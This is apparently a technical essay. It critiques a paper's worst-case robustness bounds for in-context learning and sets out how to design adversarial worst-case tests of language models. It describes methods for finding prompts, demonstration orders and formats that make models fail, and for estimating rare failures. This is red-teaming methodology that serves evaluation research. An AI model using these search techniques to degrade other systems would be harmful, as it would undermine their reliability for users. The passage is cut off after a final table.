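Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested whether larger language models tolerate more false labels, to check their theoretical claim that robustness grows with capacity. They used 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, BLOOM and OPT families. For each model, they flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to half, to find its "safe radius", the largest share at which accuracy stays above 70%. They describe the results as qualitative evidence for the theory and conclude that a model must be capable of in-context learning before it can be robust.

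A model can get a high safe radius by ignoring the labels. If half the labels in a two-class task are flipped at random, they carry no information about which class is which, and a model that depended on them could only guess. A model that still scores above 70% must be using something else, most likely what it learned in pretraining about words like "positive" and "negative". With more than half the labels flipped, the demonstrations favour the reversed rule, and a model that learned from them would do worse than guessing.

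Suppose an ideal model of this kind can already divide the inputs into two groups and uses the demonstrations only to match labels to groups, by majority vote. With nine demonstrations, the majority is right 90% of the time if each label has a 30% chance of being false, and 73% of the time if the chance is 40%. The safe radius is about 0.42 with nine demonstrations and about 0.47 with 99. It can approach 0.5 as more demonstrations are added, but never reaches it.

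| Model | Accuracy with honest labels | Accuracy with half the labels flipped | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority of nine labels | 100% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Ignores the labels but knows the task | 85% | 85% | At least 0.5 |
| Can't do the task | 55% | 50% | None |

The second model gets the best score on this measure without doing any in-context learning, so a safe radius above 0.5 in a two-class task would be a warning sign. Such a radius could only come from extending a fitted curve or from some other calculation, because the tests don't include that many flipped labels.

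The conclusion that robustness requires the ability to learn in context follows partly from how robustness is measured. A model that scores below 70% with correct labels can't stay above 70% with false ones, however little the false labels affect it. Larger models are more likely to reach the threshold, and they also tend to have learned more about the task in pretraining. Both effects would raise the average safe radius with model size even if false labels affected larger models no less than smaller ones.

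Random flips are also a mild test. Yu and colleagues' label attack on LLaMA-2-7B, a model at the top of this size range, shows that deliberately chosen flips can have a much larger effect than random ones. The theory uses the distance between task distributions, not the share of flipped labels in a prompt, so even a clean relationship between model size and safe radius would support the capacity bound only indirectly.

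Reversing all the labels, or replacing them with meaningless ones, would help show whether a model learns from its demonstrations or ignores them. If the labels are reversed, a model that learns from the demonstrations should follow the new labels, while one that ignores them would keep giving its original answers. If the labels are replaced with ones such as "A" and "B", the model that learns should still work, but the other would have no way to choose between them.

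## Computing the worst-case risk

A failed search doesn't prove that a model is safe, as Anwar and colleagues' attack on least squares showed. In the regression testbed, we don't need a search if the adversary chooses which tasks occur but leaves the demonstrations truthful, because a short calculation gives the largest error they can cause.

### The definition

Zhang (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness in In-Context Learning*, defines the worst-case risk of a model M as

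R_ρ(M) = sup { L_Q(M) : W(Q, Q₀) ≤ ρ }

Here L_Q(M) is the model's expected error when tasks come from the distribution Q, Q₀ is a reference distribution, W is a Wasserstein distance, and "sup" means the largest value (or the limit the values approach). So R_ρ is the largest expected error over all task distributions within distance ρ of the reference. At ρ = 0 it is the ordinary expected error. This Zhang is not the lead author of the one-layer analysis by Zhang and colleagues. The paper appeared in February 2026, and the July revision, which has two co-authors, is titled *Bigger Is Safer*.

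The adversary chooses only Q. The task is then drawn at random from Q, and the inputs, noise and query are also random, so the adversary can't pick a query that suits them.

The labels also stay truthful. When the adversary changes the task, the demonstrations and the right answer change with it, so a good enough learner could still answer correctly. R_ρ therefore tests only whether a model can learn an unfamiliar rule from truthful demonstrations. A low R_ρ doesn't show that the model can cope with misleading ones, because hijacking needs no change in the task distribution and can succeed even at ρ = 0. R_ρ also excludes input shifts, since the inputs stay standard Gaussian.

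### Centre, distance and radius

Zhang centres the set on the tasks expected in use, which needn't match the pretraining tasks. For the firm that sorts messages, the centre might be last year's messages. Centring the set on the pretraining distribution would instead measure how far tasks can drift from what the model was trained on. In the calculations below, the two centres are the same.

A chi-squared ball like the one Ma and colleagues use would be a poor choice in the testbed, because the chi-squared divergence between two Gaussians becomes infinite once the variance doubles, while the Wasserstein distance stays finite.

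The Wasserstein distance comes in several versions, and the choice between them matters a great deal for squared error. If the adversary moves a fraction p of the tasks by a distance D each, the average distance moved is p·D, but the expected error rises by about p·D² times a constant, because the squared error on those tasks grows roughly as D². With p·D held at 1 and the constant ignored, moving a tenth of the tasks by 10 adds 10 units of error, and moving a thousandth of them by 1,000 adds 1,000. If the radius limits only the average distance, the worst-case risk is therefore infinite for any radius above zero. The *Unified Framework* avoids this by assuming that inputs and outputs are bounded.

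Zhang uses the second-order Wasserstein distance, which replaces the average distance with the root-mean-square distance (the square root of the average squared distance). Fixing this distance at 1 also fixes p·D² at 1, so the worst case stays finite. All distances from here on are second-order Wasserstein distances.

The radius ρ has the same units as β. With d = 20 and ψ = 1, the root-mean-square length of β is √20, or about 4.5. A radius of 0.45 is enough to make every task 10% larger, and a radius of 4.5 is enough to double them all. The adversary needs a radius of √(20 + 20), or about 6.3, to replace every task with one particular rule of typical length. The theory doesn't determine the right radius for a real system, which has to be chosen from how far tasks have moved in the past or from a limit on what the adversary can do.

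### The worst case for the one-step predictor

The derivation in this subsection and the next is the author's own and starts from published error formulas. Let s be the root-mean-square length of β under the reference distribution. If the adversary moves a task from β to β′, the new length is at most |β| + |β′ − β|. The same inequality holds for root-mean-square lengths, so the adversary can't raise the root-mean-square length beyond s + ρ. The adversary can reach s + ρ by multiplying every β by 1 + ρ/s, because this moves each task by (ρ/s)·|β|, and the root mean square of those moves is ρ.

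A rule of this kind, which sends each ordinary task to its adversarial replacement, is called a transport map. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes worst-case distributions in general as reference distributions moved by such maps. Usually nobody can write the map down. Cheng, Xie and colleagues built a generative model to produce the worst-case distribution and tested it on synthetic and image data in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025). In the testbed, however, the map is just multiplication by a constant.

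Next we need the error on a single task. Suppose a one-layer network trained on noiseless prompts with N demonstrations gets a prompt with M. For standard Gaussian inputs, the exact formula of Zhang and colleagues reduces to

error(β) = γ²·( (d + 1)/M + (d + 1)²/N² )·|β|²

with γ = N/(N + d + 1). The first term in the brackets comes from the limited number of demonstrations in the prompt, and the second from the limited length of the training prompts. If M = N, the whole expression simplifies to

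error(β) = c·|β|², where c = (d + 1)/(N + d + 1)

The error depends only on the length of β, so the worst case is the distribution with the largest root-mean-square length:

R_ρ = (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) · (s + ρ)²

Replacing the distance limit with a penalty of η per unit of squared distance gives the same answer. The adversary then maximises c·|β′|² − η·|β′ − β|². If η is below c, the adversary can increase this quantity without limit by moving further. If η is above c, the best replacement for β is β·η/(η − c). The adversary moves exactly the permitted distance when η = c·(1 + s/ρ), which makes the best replacement β·(1 + ρ/s).

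For d = 20, N = 200 and s² = 20, c is 21/221, or 0.095, and the risk without a shift is 1.9. If the adversary doubles the size of every task (ρ = s), the risk rises to 7.6.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether relative or absolute error matters. Always answering zero would give an error of 20 before the shift and 80 after it. The network's error is 9.5% of that in both cases, so by this measure it learns the larger tasks as well as the smaller ones. But if the labels are sums of money, a firm that relies on the predictions loses four times as much after the shift.

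### How the method and the context change the result

Ridge regression responds to the same adversary very differently. With many demonstrations, XᵀX is close to N times the identity matrix, and the error on a task is about

(λ/(N + λ))²·|β|² + σ²·d·N/(N + λ)²

The first part arises because the penalty λ pulls the estimate towards zero, which adds more error when β is large. The second part comes from noise in the demonstrations' labels and doesn't depend on the task. Replacing |β|² with (s + ρ)² gives the worst-case risk.

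With N = 200, a noise variance of 0.25 and λ = 0.25, doubling the size of the tasks raises the first part from 0.00003 to 0.00012. The second part is 0.025 whatever the size of the tasks, or about 0.028 after allowing for the random spread of the inputs. The one-step figures above are for noiseless labels, but this doesn't explain the gap between the methods, since retraining the one-layer network with the same noise raises its two figures by only 0.02.

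The advantage depends on having enough demonstrations. With ten noiseless demonstrations in 20 dimensions, least squares has ten equations for 20 unknowns. The minimum-norm solution recovers β in the ten directions that the demonstrations cover and is zero in the others, so its squared error is on average half the squared length of β. Its risk is therefore 10 without a shift and 40 when β is doubled.

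| Method | Demonstrations | Noise variance | Risk without a shift | Risk with tasks doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | Any | Any | 20 | 80 |
| One-step predictor | 10 | 0 | 13.5 | 54 |
| Least squares | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| One-step predictor | 200 | 0 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Ridge regression | 200 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

(Each one-step row assumes training at that prompt length, and no figure includes noise in the query's own label.)

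The harm the adversary does depends on the learned algorithm and the length of the context. With ten demonstrations, the risk of least squares rises from 10 to 40, but no method could do better on average, because the demonstrations carry no information about the other ten directions. By contrast, the one-step predictor's risk of 7.6 is avoidable, because 200 demonstrations are ten times as many as are needed to determine the answer.

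Adding demonstrations to a trained one-layer network's prompt compensates for larger tasks only up to a point, because training fixes the term (d + 1)²/N², which does not shrink as M grows. A network trained with N = 40 has an error of 0.34·|β|² on 40 demonstrations, and no number of demonstrations can bring it below 0.12·|β|². If the adversary enlarges the tasks by more than 70%, adding demonstrations therefore cannot bring the error back to its original level. Shortening the prompt also increases the error, and with ten demonstrations the same network does slightly worse than always answering zero.

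### A proposed law for model size

Zhang's main theorem concerns the worst-case risk of a trained network with one layer of multi-head linear attention, on Gaussian tasks. It states that with high probability

R_ρ ≤ L_Q₀ + C₁·ρ·√(d/m) + C₂·ρ²/√N + O(1/N)

L_Q₀ is the risk without a shift, and m is the attention-head dimension, the number of coordinates an attention head uses to compare the query with a demonstration. The constants C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. The last term is a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

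Zhang derives two laws from this. The radius a model can tolerate grows at least as fast as √m, so quadrupling the head dimension m at least doubles it. The number of extra demonstrations needed to offset a shift grows as ρ². Zhang uses the √m law to explain why larger models often seem more robust, and in the February version also infers that fine-tuning a finished model can't extend its robustness beyond the radius its capacity allows. That would matter a good deal for safety work if it were right.

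But neither law follows from the bound, even if the bound is correct. When m is large, the √(d/m) term becomes negligible, but the ρ²/√N term remains. With the revision's value of 1/2 for C₂, 15 demonstrations and a tolerated increase in risk of 0.5, the bound can't certify a radius above 2.0, however large m becomes.

The law for demonstrations has a different problem. The term C₁·ρ·√(d/m) doesn't contain N, so extra demonstrations can't reduce it. They do reduce the other term, but keeping ρ²/√N constant as ρ grows requires N to grow in proportion to ρ⁴. An upper bound on risk can only show that some number of demonstrations is enough, but Zhang states the law as a number the user *must* supply, which would require a lower bound.

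### Problems in the proof

The proof starts from an equivalence to ridge regression that a single linear-attention layer can't achieve exactly. Zhang justifies the equivalence by arguing that the layer takes one step towards the minimum of the ridge objective, which is the ridge solution, but one step may not reach that minimum. Mahankali and colleagues show that the pretraining loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the network's effective weights and those of ridge regression. Training therefore brings the network as close to ridge regression as its design allows, and the table shows how large the remaining gap can be.

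Suppose we grant the equivalence anyway. The ridge formula contains the inputs, the labels and λ, but not the head dimension m. Two networks that both compute ridge regression therefore give identical predictions and have identical worst-case risk, even if one has m = 4 and the other has m = 64. The tolerable radius would then be the same for every m, which contradicts the √m law.

The proof assumes the factor 1/√m. Zhang argues that multi-head attention spreads gradient information over m subspaces and so reduces the sensitivity in any one direction, but doesn't derive the reduction from the network's formula. The meaning of m also changes, from the dimension of each head in the theorem to the number of heads in the appendix's explanation of the factor.

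The next step treats the squared error as a Lipschitz function of the task, meaning that a fixed constant limits how fast it can change. For the one-step predictor the error is c·|β|², and its slope is 2c·|β|. The slope doubles whenever β doubles, so no constant limits it everywhere. We can still compare the exact result with the bound by expanding the square:

R_ρ − R₀ = 2c·s·ρ + c·ρ²

Zhang's bound has the correct form, with one term in ρ and another in ρ². But the exact coefficients depend on c and s, and neither coefficient contains m when the network's attention can use every direction.

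A subtler problem is that the proof bounds how much the prediction changes with the task. A good predictor's output has to change with the task, yet by this measure a predictor that always outputs zero is perfectly stable. The proof should instead bound the gap between the prediction and the correct answer as the task changes, which for ridge regression is governed by λ/(N + λ).

Zhang's bound and the exact formula have opposite implications for how large the penalty λ should be. In the bound, C₁ and C₂ fall as λ rises, which the paper interprets as a stronger prior making a model less sensitive to shifts. In the exact formula, the part of the risk that depends on the shift rises with λ. At N = 200 with the tasks doubled, raising λ from 0.25 to 25 increases that part from 0.0001 to about 1. The revision's own experiment on the diversity of pretraining tasks agrees with the exact formula,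 since more varied tasks, which imply a smaller λ, gave a larger safe radius.

### What the head dimension does

The head dimension does affect a one-layer network in another way. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, studied noiseless pretraining of such a network with the rank of its key-query matrix limited to r. This matrix compares the query with each demonstration, and its rank is the number of independent directions the comparison can use, which can't exceed the head dimension. They proved that the best network of rank r keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most, treats them exactly as an unrestricted network would, and ignores the rest.

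In the testbed the inputs vary equally in all directions, so it doesn't matter which r directions the network keeps. By the author's calculation, its risk without a shift is s²·(1 − γ·r/d). With N = 200 this is 16.4 for r = 4, 5.5 for r = 16 and 1.9 for r = 20. Raising r above 20 makes no difference, because the inputs have only 20 directions.

An adversary who knows which directions the network ignores can raise the risk more than by doubling all the tasks. For r = 16 and ρ = s, doubling all the tasks raises the risk from 5.5 to 22. The best attack barely changes the coefficients in the 16 covered directions and multiplies those in the other four by about 3.2, which raises the risk to 46. The unrestricted network's worst-case risk is 7.6, so a head dimension that is slightly too small can greatly increase the worst-case risk.

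This is a threshold at the input dimension, not a square-root law. Larger transformers seem to have a similar threshold. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) repeated Garg and colleagues' experiment across a range of model sizes and found that transformers can't solve in-context regression unless the head dimension is nearly as large as the input dimension.

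Keeping more directions also exposes a network to more noise. Shi and colleagues show that a low-rank network is less sensitive to noise in its prompt because it ignores any input along the directions it has dropped. In their experiments with Llama models on five language tasks, larger models were more easily distracted, which fits this account. A larger model may therefore be safer against an adversary who shifts the tasks but less safe against one who adds noise, so a general claim that larger models are safer has to specify what the adversary can change.

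### The synthetic experiments

Zhang tested the laws on one-layer linear-attention networks with d = 20, a noise variance of 0.1 and four heads. To estimate the worst-case risk, Zhang started from the standard Gaussian task distribution and took 200 gradient steps that changed its mean and variance to increase the risk, pulling the distribution back whenever it left the permitted radius.

With m = 16 and 15 demonstrations, the risk rose with ρ, and a linear plus a quadratic term fitted the curve well (R² above 0.96). This is consistent with the theorem, but equally consistent with the exact expression 2c·s·ρ + c·ρ², so it isn't evidence that m plays any role.

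The test of the √m law is more informative. Zhang allowed risk to increase by up to 0.5 and searched for the largest safe radius at head dimensions m = 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, with 15 demonstrations. The safe radius rose in proportion to √m, with R² above 0.98, which would make it four times as large at m = 64 as at m = 4.

We can calculate what the radius should have been. In the table below, the "bound" column uses the constants in the revision and omits the unspecified remainder. The author calculated the other columns from the exact formulas, with the rank of the one-layer network limited to m.

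| Head dimension m | Safe radius by Zhang's bound | Exact, one-layer network | Exact, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

For a fully trained one-layer network, the safe radius grows by about half between m = 4 and m = 20, then doesn't grow further up to m = 64. For ridge regression, it doesn't grow at all. Neither result matches the fourfold increase in the experiment. I can't tell what produced that increase, but it is hard to attribute to the model the theorem describes.

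The bound also certifies radii that aren't safe. At m = 64 it allows a radius of 0.58, but the one-layer network reaches the tolerance at 0.09 and ridge regression reaches it at 0.22. The remainder of order 1/N might be large enough to make the bound true. But a remainder that large would dominate the bound at 15 demonstrations, and since it doesn't shrink with m, the bound would no longer support the √m law.

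For the law about demonstrations, Zhang took the risk with five demonstrations and no shift as a target, and measured how many demonstrations the network needed to meet it under shifts of up to ρ = 1.5. The extra number rose in line with ρ². The exact formula for an unrestricted one-layer network, retrained at each prompt length, gives

N_ρ − 5 = 26·(2ρ/s + ρ²/s²)

At ρ = 0.75 this is about 9 extra demonstrations, and at ρ = 1.5 about 20. Doubling the shift roughly doubles the number, whereas a ρ² law would quadruple it. With the rank limited to 16, as in the experiment, the numbers are about 14 and 35. Noiseless least squares would need only about 4 and 7 extra, and never more than 15, because 20 demonstrations determine β whatever its size.

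The revision adds a comparison of the bound with simulated worst-case risk at 189 combinations of ρ, m and N, and the bound holds at every one. The simulation uses ridge regression with at least 30 demonstrations, usually in 20 dimensions. A shift in truthful tasks has almost no effect in this setting, so almost any positive bound would pass. With m = 16, N = 60 and ρ = 2, for example, the exact increase in risk is about 0.0002, while the bound allows an increase of 3.4.

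The gap between the bound and the simulated risk is also puzzling. The revision reports that it averages 36 to 74% and narrows as ρ grows. For ridge regression on truthful tasks, it should widen, because the bound rises quickly while the risk barely changes. The simulated adversary probably did more than shift the tasks.

### What the revision concedes and what Lean checked

The revision is much more cautious than the February version about applying the laws elsewhere. It calls their extension to networks of up to four layers an empirical conjecture. It now calls an experiment on film reviews with BERT, a fixed language encoder, only a "sanity check", because the encoder doesn't do in-context learning and the perturbation doesn't respect the Wasserstein limit. For the 21 language models, it acknowledges that flipping labels is only a stand-in for a Wasserstein shift. It also notes that widening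 the attention heads increases the compute needed to run a model, which grows roughly as m².

One experiment uses the laws to build a tool that recommends a model size and a number of demonstrations. For a shift of ρ = 1.5, it recommends 138 demonstrations, 115 of them to offset the shift, and a head dimension of at least 77. The revision rightly warns against using such figures as practical guidance. By the exact formula, ridge regression with 40 demonstrations and the paper's noise level would lose about 1% in accuracy from this shift, and one extra demonstration would more than make up for it.

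These concessions all concern how far the laws extend beyond one layer of linear attention. They don't address the problems within that setting, where the laws don't match the known exact formulas.

The revision also reports that Lean 4, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the main results. The formal proofs have no missing steps, but they take several results as axioms, including the duality theorem that converts a maximum over distributions into a simpler problem. The verified results therefore depend on those axioms, and Lean can't confirm that the formal statements describe a transformer.

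The list of verified results includes the equivalence with ridge regression. The argument of Mahankali and colleagues rules out this equivalence for a single linear-attention layer, so the formal version must either be weaker or rest on a false assumption. The list also includes a lower bound on the error of a model given only a compressed version of its prompt. As printed, this bound rises as the compressed prompt retains more relevant information, so it could imply an error rate of 100% for a prompt that fully determines the answer.

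## What a worst-case test of a language model needs

In the regression testbed, a formula gives the model's error on every task, so anyone can calculate the worst case. Nobody has such a formula for a language model. To measure its worst-case risk, a tester has to produce prompts and look for those on which the model does worst. Such a test has seven parts:

| Part | What the tester chooses | What it yields | How it can fail |
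|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tasks | Tasks like those expected in use | An ordinary error rate for comparison | The model has already trained on them, or nobody would ever set them |
| Permitted shifts | What the adversary may change, and by how much | The set of prompts that "worst" refers to | Wide limits let the adversary change the right answer, and narrow ones exclude real attacks |
| Reference solver | A person or method that gets the same context as the model | The error that no solver could be expected to avoid | The solver is weak, or knows things the prompt doesn't contain |
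| Adversary's knowledge and budget | What the adversary sees and how often they can query the model | An attack of known strength | A real attacker knows more or tries for longer |
| Search method | How to pick the next prompt to try | Prompts with large errors | It gets stuck, and the tester takes this for safety |
| Score | What counts as an error | A number for each prompt | It marks right answers as wrong |
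| Report | Which numbers to publish | A claim that others can check | It gives a worst score without the budget behind it |

### Tasks and permitted shifts

The reference tasks should be new to the model and to any training the developer has done to protect it against attacks. A result from meta-learning shows why. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. It resembles in-context learning, except that the network usually adjusts some of its weights for each task.

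Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the examples that make such networks do worst. Every example was an unaltered photograph with its correct label. Given one example for each of five classes, one network sorted 71% of new photographs correctly on average. With the worst examples the search found, it got 5% right, while guessing would get 20%. They then trained the network on the worst examples. Its worst accuracy rose from 10% to 93% on the classes used in training, but stayed at 5% on new classes. Testing only on the training classes would therefore have missed the remaining weakness.

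A worst-case test needs a rule for what happens to the right answer under each permitted shift. The simplest rule is that the answer must stay the same. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests a reordered prompt only when the expected answer is unchanged. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) let the answer change but determine it again under the same task. If an edit turns "I can say this film is wonderful" into "I can't say this film is wonderful", the label changes from positive to negative, so the demonstration is still correct.

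Requiring a minimum similarity between the edited text and the original can't replace such a rule. Qiu and colleagues' edits to film reviews reverse the sentiment, yet the edited reviews have an average similarity of 0.92 to the originals, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A test that allowed any edit scoring above 0.9 and kept the old labels could fill the prompt with mislabeled demonstrations.

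### Whether the prompt determines the answer

Since a prompt that nobody could answer is an unfair test, the tester should measure the excess error on the same prompts:

excess error = model's error − reference solver's error

Suppose the demonstrations in one prompt fit two opposite rules, and the model and the solver both get half the queries wrong. On another prompt, the model gets 30% wrong and the solver 2%. A search for the largest error would pick the first prompt, even though the errors there don't show a weakness in the model, since the solver does no better. Searching for the largest excess error, which is the model's error rate minus the solver's, would instead pick the second prompt, where the model does 28 percentage points worse than it could have.

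This problem has come up in practice. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) search computer-generated scenes for ones that a vision network misreads. They note that two earlier methods for generating hard game levels maximised regret, the gap between an agent's result and an achievable one, because maximising the agent's loss would have produced impossible levels. Their own programs avoid scenes that nobody could interpret, such as one showing only the legs of a chair. In theoretical work, an ideal predictor can act as the solver. For example, Kumano measures how far error exceeds the lowest level that any predictor could reach.

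A weak solver hides the model's failures because it makes the same mistakes, while a solver with extra information makes the model look worse than it is. On one of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, the worst examples gave an accuracy of 3%, while a classifier trained on 400 photographs per class reached 94%. So the network's features can separate the classes, but one photograph per class may not be enough to learn how to separate them.

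*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests people under the same conditions as models. Both have to infer a hidden rule of a text game from demonstrations, some of which follow no pattern. Seven people tried one version of each task type, but each type has 20 versions, so a search for the worst case could settle on one that nobody had tried. The game also allows just enough attempts to try every option, so a model that succeeds only near the limit may not have learned the rule.

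A human comparison would also help interpret Qiu and colleagues' main result. They gave models 32 demonstrations of film-review sentiment. When they edited every demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing demonstrations with irrelevant facts lowered accuracy much less, so the models weren't just distracted. But if the edits mostly add negations, the demonstrations also fit the rule "give the opposite of the first impression". Only the instruction, which described the task as sentiment analysis, ruled out that reading. Most people would probably follow the instruction, in which case the drop is a real failure.

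### How much random sampling can miss

Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks at random and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than about 1% of tasks. This is little comfort if an adversary needs only one failing task:

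| Share of tasks that fail | Chance that 300 random tasks miss them all | Random tasks needed to find one with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | About 460 |
| 0.1% | 0.74 | About 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | About 46,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.9997 | About 4.6 million |

If a model fails on 0.1% of tasks, a random sample of 5,000 tasks will include at least one failure with a probability of just over 0.99. If testing each task takes 20 queries, testing the whole sample takes 100,000.

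Rare failures also matter without an adversary. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a test can miss failures because a model in use receives far more queries than a model under test. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate, so a failure rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 failures in a million queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this calculation to compare models.

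Estimating the rate of a rare failure needn't take millions of queries. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two approaches on small language models. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q that favours failures, and corrects for this by weighting each input x by its ordinary probability P(x) divided by Q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ F(x_i)·P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

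Here F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If failures make up one input in a million under P and one in ten under Q, each sampled failure gets an average weight of 1/100,000. The other approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates to the rare output. Importance sampling worked better, and both methods outperformed plain random sampling.

Later methods reach the rare event in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of passing successive score levels. For example, if there are six levels and one in ten of the samples that reach each level passes it, the overall probability is one in a million, and each level needs only a moderate number of samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) periodically moves the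 sampling budget towards unfinished texts that look likely to end in failure.

These methods estimate how often a model fails under a stated distribution, not how badly it can fail. If Q never produces one kind of failure, the estimate will be too low, and the sample will contain no evidence of the error.

### What the adversary can see

An adversary who sees the query before choosing the rest of the prompt is much stronger than one who has to choose first. Let a(s, q) be the model's accuracy on query q when the adversary makes choice s. The two worst-case accuracies over n queries are

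adversary chooses first: min_s (1/n) Σ_q a(s, q)

adversary sees each query: (1/n) Σ_q min_s a(s, q)

Worst-case accuracy can be far lower when an adversary picks a wording for each query than when they must pick one wording for all queries. Suppose a user can word a request in 11 ways, each of which gets 80% of queries right, and whether one wording succeeds is independent of whether the others do. Accuracy is 80% whichever single wording the adversary picks. But an adversary who picks a wording for each query can make the model fail unless all 11 wordings succeed, which lowers accuracy to 0.8¹¹, or about 9%.

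*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measured the second kind of worst case. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of a set of everyday requests, and people checked and corrected them. The score was the estimated chance that a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, would prefer the tested model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's own. Llama 2 70B scored 29% on average across the originals and paraphrases, 9% when only the worst wording of each request counted, and 55% when only the best did. The worst wording was picked separately for each request, so the 9% doesn't show that the model would score that low with any one style of wording.

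The result also depends on how many wordings the adversary can try. Cao and colleagues calculated the worst score for smaller sets of wordings:

| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, worst score | 29.2% | 21.0% | 15.4% | 11.2% | 9.4% |

The numbers don't quite support their conclusion that the scores converge quickly. From the eighth wording on, the nth wording lowers the score by about 6/n percentage points. Decreases of this kind add up without limit, although the score can't go below zero. If the pattern continued, 22 wordings would bring the score down to about 5%. A worst score therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of prompts tried.

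### How to search

If the permitted set is small, the tester can try everything in it. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on every order of two to six demonstrations (720 orders for six), with 100 queries from each of two tasks. More than half of the queries on one task, and more than 80% on the other, had an order that cut the score to half its average or less. No demonstration was false or missing, and an ideal predictor would ignore the order, so these drops are good evidence of a weakness.

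Adding demonstrations generally raised the average score in this experiment but could lower the worst score. Part of the reason may be that six demonstrations can be ordered in 720 ways and two in only two ways, and the minimum of more scores tends to be lower. Testing the same number of randomly chosen orders at each prompt length would separate this from any real effect of longer prompts.

Trying every possibility soon becomes impossible, since ten demonstrations can be arranged in 3.6 million orders. Agarwal and colleagues had 400 candidate photographs for each of five classes, which gives about ten trillion ways to choose one per class. They used a greedy search, which tries every candidate for one class while holding the other four choices fixed, keeps the one that gives the worst result, and moves on to the next class. Three rounds through all five classes take about 6,000 trials.

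In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) searched over prompt formats, which differ in the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering around the text. In one four-class task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

Scoring 320 formats on 1,000 queries each would take 320,000 evaluations. Sclar and colleagues used Thompson sampling to reduce that number. The method keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each format, draws one value at random from each range, and tests the format with the lowest draw on 20 more queries. It then updates that format's range and repeats. The formats that seem worst get most of the queries, but uncertain ones still get some. A second search looks for the best format in the same way. With 51,200 evaluations, the accuracy gap between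 the best and worst formats found was within 1 percentage point of the true gap. Splitting the evaluations equally among the formats gave an error of up to 4 points.

With a similar search budget, Sclar and colleagues found a median gap of 17 points and a largest gap of 88 across 53 tasks for Llama 2 70B with one demonstration. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6 points and the largest gap was 56. Both models are old, so these numbers are mainly useful as evidence that the search works.

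The right search method depends on whether similar prompts give similar results. Similar prompt formats often don't. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one small change from the last, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction twice. It did so in about 33% of chains, the rate expected from a random order. This gives a search that improves a prompt step by step little information about which change to try next. Nugent and Deng expected difficulty to vary fairly smoothly with features such as lighting and layout, so they used a method that keeps a set of candidate scenes and moves it towards the harder ones. They allowed up to 2 million queries to attack one network.

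Another language model can propose the tests when the text is open-ended. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) describes a system that generates a hypothesis about a weakness, writes questions to test it, and groups the failures into tasks. The system found hundreds of tasks on which leading models of the time failed systematically. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) applies a similar idea to assistants that answer questions about meetings, and uses the results of each round to plan the next. It found 2.5 times as many failures as random questions did. That helps, but if the same factor applied to a failure with a rate of one in a million, finding it with 95% confidence would still take about 1.2 million tries.

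The tester usually has to repeat the search for every model. In Cao and colleagues' test, the three Llama 2 models shared the same worst wording in only 2% of cases, and attacks on demonstrations often transfer poorly too. But failures found by task elicitation often carried over to other models, perhaps because models are more likely to share gaps in skill than sensitivities to wording.

### What a failed search proves

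A search shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst prompt it found. Only a proof or a complete search gives an upper limit:

largest error found ≤ true worst-case error ≤ proven limit

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) presents an algorithm that proves limits on how much a transformer's output can change when part of the input varies. The limit is tighter when that part can only be a reordering of a fixed string. Such proofs become more useful as the set of permitted inputs narrows, but they also cover fewer attacks.

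A tester can at least check whether the search method works. They can run it on a system whose worst case is already known, as Anwar and colleagues did with least squares, or plant a failure in a copy of the model and see whether the search finds it.

### Scoring the worst prompt again

The lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 200 tasks, and the tester scores each task on 20 queries. The lowest score has these probabilities:

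| Lowest observed score among 200 tasks | Probability |
|---|---|
| 60% or higher | 0.13 |
| 55% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 45% or lower | 0.11 |

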